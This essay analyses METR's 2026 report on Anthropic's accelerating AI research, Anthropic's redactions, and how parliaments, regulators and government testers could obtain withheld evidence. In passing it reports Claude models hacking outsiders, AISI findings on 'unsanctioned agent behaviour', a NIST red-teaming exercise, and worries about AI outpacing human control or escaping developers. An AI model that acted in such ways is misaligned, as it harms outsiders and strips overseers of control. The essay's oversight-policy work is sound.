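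The assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 50%, 80% and 95% of a benchmark. If task difficulty follows the curve in the formula above, the second improvement is about 12% larger than the first, so progress has sped up. If it follows a bell curve, the same scores make the second improvement about 5% smaller, so progress has slowed slightly. An acceleration of 1.1 would hardly be worth a report, so relying on this assumption is a more serious weakness than the published interval suggests.

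The choice of models also affects the result. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for its Claude Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it added models that Anthropic had not yet released. These models matter more than the small numerical difference suggests, because they help to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one leap with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace.

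Suppose again that the old rate was 14 points a year, and that a single breakthrough added 7 points. Progress that year would be 21 points, or 1.5 times the old rate. Over two years it would be 35 points instead of 28, or only 1.25 times, and the apparent acceleration would keep shrinking. If later models keep moving further above the old trend, the speed-up is more likely to last. METR found a lasting speed-up more plausible because of the newest unreleased models, though they cover only a few months.

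METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than that, the same recent progress would be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.6. The index also focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on these than on work that requires more judgement. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further recently.

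METR therefore gives a broader judgement as well as the benchmark figure. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

This range is slightly wider than the 95% interval for the benchmarks, even though METR had seen far more than benchmarks by then. The two aren't strictly comparable, because this range isn't a formal interval. But even with the private evidence, METR evidently couldn't settle on a precise number.

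METR's team had not expected this result. They thought a large acceleration would be surprising because research usually becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out, and progress had depended on ever more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. These expectations make it less likely that METR just found what it was looking for.

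### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) did not cause its progress to speed up. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but steady growth can't by itself explain the acceleration.

The remaining explanations are harder to separate. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. By October 2026, it subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's overall rate of progress had doubled, that share would mean the company would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. If the rate had risen only 1.3 times, AI would have added just 24% of the old rate, a much smaller effect. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

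The published interviews support both kinds of explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much AI sped up their work. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them, and because a person's productivity is not the same as a company's rate of progress. For example, suppose a ten-week project consists of four weeks of staff work and six weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, the project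 still takes more than six weeks, so it finishes only about 1.6 times as fast.

People may also misjudge their own productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those answers.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. In April, it described this as very unlikely. A claim of a twelvefold gain needs even stronger evidence, though the models have improved since then.

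Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and found that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result depends heavily on his assumption about quality. If AI writes longer code than a person would for the same job, the eightfold increase represents less research. Kwa's colleagues also disagree with him, and he notes that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

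Kwa's estimate is also for individual researchers, who can become more productive without the company improving its models equally fast. The polls, interviews and code are therefore consistent with METR's conclusion, but also with a much smaller speed-up.

People still direct most of the research. METR learned that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In figures published in September, Anthropic rated its research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. It had reached that level for 26% of the work by August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share had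 been under 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

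Anthropic used this right extensively. Besides the detailed description of the data, it redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. The redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The full report estimates how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and better algorithms. METR assures readers that faster growth in compute was not the cause, but they can't see how it divided up the rest.

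METR's public version includes a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says it accounts for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in this table or elsewhere in the text. Readers should therefore be able to tell which conclusions had supporting evidence removed, even if they can't see that evidence. But METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information it had to remove.

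According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. It may still have been the most informative evidence, and it probably moved METR's team towards a higher estimate of acceleration, since they began by expecting little. thezvi, by contrast, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence simply strengthens its case, and sees the benchmark argument as merely the part that METR could publish.

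### What readers can check

The redactions affected METR's conclusions unequally.

| METR's conclusion | What the public has | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | The trend, its interval, and points on a chart for unreleased models | Anthropic's internal tests and scores |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | The benchmark trend, interview remarks and poll results | How METR weighed the redacted evidence |
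| AI causes most of the acceleration | The same interviews and polls, and Anthropic's automation figures | The estimate of about 80% |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | METR's statement that it is confident | The compute figures |
| No significant bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | METR's statement and its warning that it may be wrong | The analysis of each bottleneck |

The benchmark trend is the easiest to check. A statistician can question how METR fitted it, and people with access to Anthropic's public models can run other benchmarks on them. But they can't run benchmarks on the unreleased models, which provide some of the best evidence that the faster trend is continuing.

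Outsiders can also look for an acceleration in data that doesn't come from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This gives only limited support to METR's finding, because Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before answering), which companies began releasing about a year before October 2025. An earlier acceleration across the industry doesn't show that Anthropic sped up again afterwards, or that AI was doing the research.

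Revenue is an even less direct check. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about ten times each year and OpenAI three to four times. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company is speeding up.

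The conclusion about bottlenecks depends most on METR's judgement. METR looked at four possible limits over the next 12 months:

- algorithmic progress, if good new ideas become harder to find
- training compute, if Anthropic can't get enough chips to train larger models
- experiment compute, if researchers have more ideas than they have chips to test them on
- data, if the company runs out of useful material to train on

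METR found no evidence that any of these would significantly slow progress. It infers a "significant risk" that progress will accelerate further, although it says it may be missing important bottlenecks.

METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. The information it was refused might have changed its view again, so the refusals matter more than their small number suggests. Readers don't know what METR asked for in those cases or which topics the interviews excluded, so they can't judge in which direction the missing information might have moved METR's view.

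Officials can still reasonably use the conclusion to prepare for faster progress, but they should be more cautious about using it to predict how fast progress will be. Searching for 11 weeks without finding a limit would mean little on its own, but METR had detailed internal data and help from people who would probably know of any obvious limit.

### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld what was driving the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He described this as a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though the company was still assessing it.

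The roadmap argument could apply to more than technical instructions. For example, if METR had published that most of the gain came from one stage of training, competitors would know where to put their researchers. Even a rough percentage could save them months of trying other things.

But competitors can already learn from the public version that AI assistance probably accounts for most of the gain, that faster growth in training compute does not, and that researchers now test ideas they once skipped. It's unclear how much more competitors would learn from, say, a list of the bottlenecks ranked by how likely they are to matter. Anthropic might have a good answer, but readers can't assess it without seeing what the company removed.

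The commercial argument needs particular scrutiny because Anthropic was preparing to go public later in November, in what could be the largest stock market debut ever. A report that its research has doubled in speed is worrying for safety but may well attract investors. Anthropic's willingness to let this main finding appear is therefore weaker evidence of candour than if the finding could only hurt the company.

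METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them. It wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", given how important the questions are. McCandlish stressed that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". Both statements can be true, because METR's independence doesn't help readers check its conclusions.

### Alarm and doubt

Some readers thought the report confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. thezvi was surprised mainly that so many people, including METR's team, were surprised. He thought the speed-up was several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have preferred fewer redactions. He also supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

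The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included, and that AI companies also use far more computing power with their models than the public can. This gives governments a strong reason to want regular information about models in internal use, whether or not METR's estimate is right.

Others used the findings to predict when AI might take over the research. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

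These forecasts go well beyond METR's evidence. The share of work led by Claude, as published by Anthropic, rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that pace it would reach 100% around February 2028, but six months is a very short period to project the next eighteen from. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising the work, because Anthropic's definition of work led by Claude includes human supervision. The last tasks that AI takes over may also be the hardest.

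Critics faulted Anthropic for the speed-up as well as the redactions. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. METR was then a month into an investigation that would find Anthropic moving about twice as fast as before. Some AI safety researchers and commentators called the company's approach contradictory, according to The Indian Express. METR's finding gives officials a reason to ask what Anthropic itself has changed since September, though the company could say that it would gain little by slowing down alone, since Amodei had asked the industry to slow down together.

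People who doubt the estimate also have good arguments. The benchmark data can support an acceleration as low as 1.1, some of METR's own staff disagreed with the central figure, and the largest productivity claims come from emoji votes. A sceptic could accept everything in the public version and still think Anthropic had sped up only modestly. METR's reply would presumably depend partly on the redacted evidence, which it can't use publicly.

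Anthropic could settle some of this in the analysis McCandlish has promised by publishing a rough range for each cause of the speed-up, the subjects on which it refused METR's requests, and enough benchmark scores for others to test the assumptions about task difficulty. These would be more useful than a new overall estimate, which would add little to METR's.

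## Can public officials obtain what companies withhold?

Anthropic's redactions keep METR's evidence from governments as well as the public. Three weeks after the report came out, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full text, and the company refused.

### The committee's letters

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026. The committee has eleven MPs from three parties and scrutinises the government department of the same name, which shares responsibility for AI policy with the Cabinet Office. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Byrne asked for METR's unredacted report, or the missing material in some other form, and the basis for each redaction. The missing material includes METR's projections of how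 future models will perform, which could help legislators judge how long they have to prepare.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, the day of Byrne's deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious, but refused to provide either the report or the omitted information. White's single explanation for all the redactions was that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

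That is a reason not to publish the material, but it doesn't explain why eleven MPs couldn't read it in private. Byrne (2026) made this point the same day in a letter with the same title, and asked for a copy "on a confidential basis" by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That criticism is slightly unfair, since a worry about speeding up other developers is partly a worry about safety. Anthropic does not appear to have answered publicly yet.

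### What a select committee can order

Byrne's second letter asks for the report but doesn't mention the committee's power to compel Anthropic to provide it. That power comes mainly from the House of Commons' Standing Order No. 152, which lets departmental select committees send for "persons, papers and records". Committees nearly always start with an invitation. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a formal order, and if that fails it can report the matter to the whole House, which can declare the person in contempt.

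Little usually happens to people whom the House of Commons finds in contempt. The House last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in 1880. In 2019 it found the political strategist Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, and formally admonished him. Less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons' Privileges Committee proposed making it a criminal offence to ignore a summons, which would require a new law.

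A committee also can't enforce an order against someone outside the UK. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined repeated invitations from a Commons committee in 2018 and faced no penalty. Anthropic and METR are in California. The committee could send an order to White, who represents Anthropic in the UK, but White could reply that the document belongs to the parent company.

The same 2018 inquiry did obtain internal Facebook documents another way. The committee learnt that the founder of a US software firm, who had obtained the documents through a lawsuit, was in London with them. The Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the House's orders, went to his hotel, and the founder eventually handed them over. A Californian court had sealed the documents, but the committee published about 250 pages.

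An order can therefore work on someone who is in the country and has the papers. The case also gives Anthropic a reason to hesitate over Byrne's offer of confidentiality. Parliamentary privilege protects MPs from being sued over what they publish in their proceedings, so Anthropic would mostly be relying on the committee to keep its word. Committees often take evidence in private and keep it private, but that evidence isn't normally worth this much to a company's competitors.

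Most of the committee's influence comes from publicity. In September it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind to a hearing, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, and all four sent representatives on 13 October. Companies find it embarrassing to miss a hearing, but less so to refuse to hand over a document, especially when they can give a reason that sounds responsible.

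### Congress, the FTC and the European Commission

US congressional committees have the stronger power to subpoena documents and testimony from people and companies in the United States, where most frontier developers are. If someone refuses, Congress can refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution or ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Prosecution depends on the administration in office, and a court case can take longer than an AI model stays in use.

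In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the chief executives of five technology companies, including Google's parent company and Meta, for documents about content moderation. Letters have been an easier first step with AI companies, but a letter gives Congress only the company's own account. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. As thezvi points out, the company later walked this back. A committee with the transcripts could have formed its own view at the time.

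Subpoenas may become more likely in January 2027, when the new Congress begins. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks a strong AI law would still be difficult to pass, because President Trump could veto it. But a committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature or 60 votes in the Senate. Some members also want to hear from AI companies' employees, who may know which documents to ask for. After Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from those employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

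A congressional committee can release what it obtains, and the US Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing or on the floor. A company that gives Congress a trade secret is therefore in much the same position as one that gives it to a UK parliamentary committee. In practice, committees often negotiate terms, such as letting staff read a document without keeping a copy.

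The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, can demand documents for an investigation. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It used that power in January 2024 to get information about AI partnerships from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers.

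The FTC can't publish trade secrets, so most of what it collects stays confidential unless it brings a case. But the law doesn't let it withhold the material from congressional committees, so evidence a company gave in confidence might still reach legislators. The FTC's job also limits what it looks for. It would have good reason to ask whether Anthropic's public statements about research speed misled anyone, but much less reason to ask whether the country was prepared for faster AI progress.

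Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. If these aren't enough to assess whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the provider's ordinary interface or broader access, including to source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

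The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how they work. The duties apply to models on the EU market, but it is less clear how far they extend to a model that a company uses only in-house. Commission staff must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so if the Commission obtained METR's full report, it could act on the report but couldn't simply forward a copy to Byrne.

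Illinois is due to require audits of frontier developers from 2028. These would be useful for routine checks, but officials who want to know how fast AI is improving today would have to wait more than a year for the first audit. How much they learn will also depend on whether they get the auditor's full findings or only a summary.

### Governments' own testers

Officials could also get evidence by testing models themselves. UK AISI, founded in 2023, is the best-known government tester. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's expertise internationally recognised but points out that it is not a regulator and that its access depends on companies' cooperation. Nothing guarantees that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will change anything if the institute disagrees with the company's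 safety assessment.

In November 2023, nine companies agreed to let governments test their frontier models before release. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) describes how the UK government planned to turn these promises into law and then delayed the bill. The UK still had no such law when the committee reported in November 2026.

Companies have not always given the institute early access. TIME confirmed that UK AISI had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google released it in March 2025, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. Google had promised at an international summit to report its risk assessments publicly and to say whether outside testers had taken part. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google published only a six-page document, three weeks after the model became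 available.

In the second case, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, before UK AISI had had a chance to test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and that similar US organisations did get access. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same story. If the suspicion is right, a British law might not have helped much, because Anthropic would have faced conflicting pressure from the two governments.

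In both cases MPs could have learned about the gap from the press. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister Kanishka Narayan refused to say, writing that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. But in September, after the news about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered to ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the government can apparently discuss access when the answer is reassuring.

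The institute aims to publish its results where it can. For Mythos 5, for example, it published a post on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour". But its main audience is the government. In another written answer, in April 2026, Narayan described its role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. Ministers may therefore see much that MPs don't.

MPs had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to its director in September that a July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. It gave evidence on 13 October, the same day as the companies.

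MPs learned of the institute's most important assessment so far from the prime minister. On 30 November, Andy Burnham read a committee of senior MPs parts of a letter from UK AISI. The letter said that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models appeared to be accelerating. It also said the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes these passages. Burnham also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. MPs can now read what the institute believes, but they would also need the evidence to judge how well founded it is. Four days later, Byrne was still asking Anthropic for some of the best evidence on the same question.

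In the United States, the main tester is CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its arrangements are also voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let its predecessor test major models before and after release. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

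CAISI has published detailed evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. To test unreleased American models, CAISI, like METR, depends on companies that expect discretion. Anthropic made public CAISI's judgement that Fable 5's safeguards were strong. A government tester that relies on companies' permission can tell its own government more than a nonprofit could, but probably can't tell the public much more.

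### What governments keep back

Governments also withhold evidence they collected themselves. In October 2024, researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, organised the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The systems included Meta's open-weight Llama model and a tool for making AI avatars. Participants found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data.

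NIST wrote a report on the exercise but had not published it by August 2025, when WIRED described its contents. People involved told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. No company appears to have demanded secrecy, and the systems were products people could already use.

The delay has made the report much less useful. The exercise tested models that are now about two years old, so most of the 139 methods are probably of historical interest. The report's criticism of NIST's guidance might have stayed useful for longer. The exercise used the agency's risk framework to organise the testing, and some parts of the framework turned out to be too vague to use. Companies and other governments were adopting the same framework and could have learned from this.

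The US government has also declined to publish its rules for AI security. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from both left and right asked the Trump administration to release this framework. It may contain details that would help an attacker. But if officials can withhold the rules as well as the results, outsiders can't judge how demanding a test a company has passed.

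This weakens the case for giving governments more confidential information without requiring them to publish any of it. A law that made Anthropic give METR's full report to a ministry would help the officials who read it, but MPs and voters might learn nothing new unless the law also said what the ministry had to publish.

### Evidence or assurance?

Several recent measures promise independent review of AI companies' work rather than access for officials. The clearest example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Nothing reported about the accord gives officials a right to read an auditor's findings, so they would mostly learn that a company had hired an auditor.

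California has gone further in deciding who counts as an independent checker. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

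The registry would help an official who doesn't know whether an auditor has a financial interest in its client. It would make the auditor's conclusion more reasonable to trust, but it wouldn't give the official the material behind that conclusion. If METR had been on the registry in November, California would have known that METR met its standards, but Anthropic could still have made the same redactions.

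Investors rely on audited accounts without reading the auditor's working papers. This works fairly well because accountants follow detailed common standards and a regulator inspects the auditors' work. AI evaluation has only the beginnings of such standards and inspections. METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic, for example, depended heavily on one assumption about task difficulty. A second auditor could follow a respectable method and reach a very different number, and an official who saw only the two conclusions couldn't tell why they differed.

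On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would bring California closer to getting evidence from companies. The state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. If these proposals become law, the state will need detailed evidence at short notice, because a certificate issued months earlier would be of little help to an official deciding whether to shut down a model.

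### How bank supervisors get their evidence

Anthropic compares METR's employee-like access with bank supervision. The comparison is worth pursuing because bank supervisors have long dealt with secret information that matters to the public.

US regulators have a legal right to examine a bank's affairs. They choose the examiners and decide what to look at, and the bank can't redact a loan file before they read it. The bank can also give them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. METR's team at Anthropic has no access to privileged information. A similar privilege rule for AI would remove one of the better reasons for withholding it, the risk of losing the privilege.

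Suppose a bank has $100 billion in risk-adjusted assets and must hold capital worth at least 8% of them. It estimates its capital at $8.1 billion and tells the public that it is above the minimum. An examiner reads the loan files and finds that $200 million of the loans are probably worthless. That lowers the bank's capital to about $7.9 billion, slightly below the minimum, and the regulator can make it raise more or restrict its dividends.

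Readers of the public version of Anthropic's August report similarly couldn't tell how close the company was to its threshold. METR could only suggest clearer wording. A bank examiner in METR's place could have required the company to correct its figures and acted on the answer. Banks also have to publish their actual capital ratio, so in that case investors would have seen 8.1% and known how close it was.

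The comparison is limited because accountants broadly agree on how to value a loan, while there is no accepted way to measure how much AI speeds up research. An examiner with access to every document at Anthropic might still have been about as uncertain as METR's team.

Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret. A bank may not publish even its own supervisory rating. The public gets standard financial figures every quarter and, for the largest banks, the results of annual stress tests. The secrecy is meant to encourage frankness and avoid bank runs, but outsiders can't easily notice when supervisors do nothing. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published these details only after the failure. Supervisors had much of the evidence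 they needed but hadn't acted forcefully enough.

### Comparing the remedies

Proposals for AI mostly combine three approaches.

| Remedy | Who sees the evidence | Closest equivalent in finance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure to a regulator | Officials | Bank examination | The public can't tell whether officials acted |
| Statutory access for evaluators | Evaluators, and officials if the law requires it | A "skilled person" review in the UK | A company may pick a lenient evaluator |
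| Mandatory audits | The auditor | The annual audit of a company's accounts | Officials may get only a verdict |

The UK committee wants a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and stop a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called in July for a regulator that could compel companies to give access to models for testing. It isn't currently obvious who would receive the evidence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many UK regulators deal with some of AI's harms but that no single body coordinates them. Narayan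 (2026) told Byrne in September that the government was keeping the full range of interventions "under consideration".

Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress takes the second approach. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. The evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. This legal duty would be a considerable improvement on METR's current position.

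But the duty might not cover findings like METR's in November. The bill focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developers' control. Evidence that research has doubled in speed suggests how soon such dangers might arrive, but it would probably not count as evidence of an imminent danger. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so officials in California and New York could lose information while federal officials gained it.

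British financial regulation offers a useful way to combine the approaches. Regulators can choose an outside expert, known as a skilled person, to report to them on a firm, and can make the firm pay. An AI regulator with the same power could have METR or another evaluator do the work at the developer's expense. The developer couldn't pick a more lenient evaluator the next year or redact the regulator's copy, though a public version could still leave out trade secrets. METR doesn't accept payment from developers, so the money might have to go through the regulator.

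I think this is the best option for the kind of evidence METR collected, because evaluators would supply expertise that few regulators have. Mandatory audits are better suited to routine questions, such as whether a company follows its own safety framework. In the case that prompted Byrne's letters, the report already exists, so giving a regulator a copy would take almost no extra work.

### Leaks, expertise and capture

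Companies' main objection is that governments leak. If 20 MPs, clerks and advisers read a document, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18%. With three readers it is about 3%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might reasonably share a document with a few named officials but not with a whole committee.

In late November, a cyberattack apparently carried out with AI tools forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said there was no evidence that the attackers took personal data. He also told MPs that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

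A secure reading room would deal with much of this, since officials could read the report on paper or on the company's own computer without making a copy. MPs have suggested something similar for plans about Britain's own AI capabilities. In a report covered by Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, they proposed sharing sensitive information with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which is used to handling secrets. Companies' own security isn't perfect either. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing models from American companies, and so has fuller access to them than the US government does. If he is right, companies protect rather little by refusing to show an allied government a summary of the evidence.

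A second objection is that officials wouldn't understand what they obtained. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Eleven MPs with a small staff would probably need help. UK AISI is the obvious source, but it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the company's next model, so it might hesitate to tell MPs that the redactions were unjustified. A legal right to test models would remove that pressure, which is an argument for statutory access even if companies currently cooperate. CAISI has a more basic problem, because its budget of $10 million a year wouldn't pay for many of the specialists that AI companies are competing to hire.

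The third worry is capture, in which officials come to see things as the industry does. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this a clear conflict of interest. It doesn't allege that he misused any information. But a regulator with full access to AI companies would have many staff who knew those companies would like to hire them.

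US banking rules partly address this problem by making senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they were responsible for. A longer wait might be sensible in AI, where an official's knowledge of one company's methods could be very valuable to a competitor, but it would also make hiring harder for an agency that can't match the companies' salaries. Rotating the agency's staff among the companies they examine would also help, though they would become less familiar with each company's systems.

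Regulators could also publish how many warnings they have given each company and how long each warning has gone unresolved, without describing the technical details. Companies would dislike this, and a raw count could mislead, because a company that lets examiners see more may receive more warnings. But MPs would know the warnings exist and could ask why one had gone unresolved for a year.
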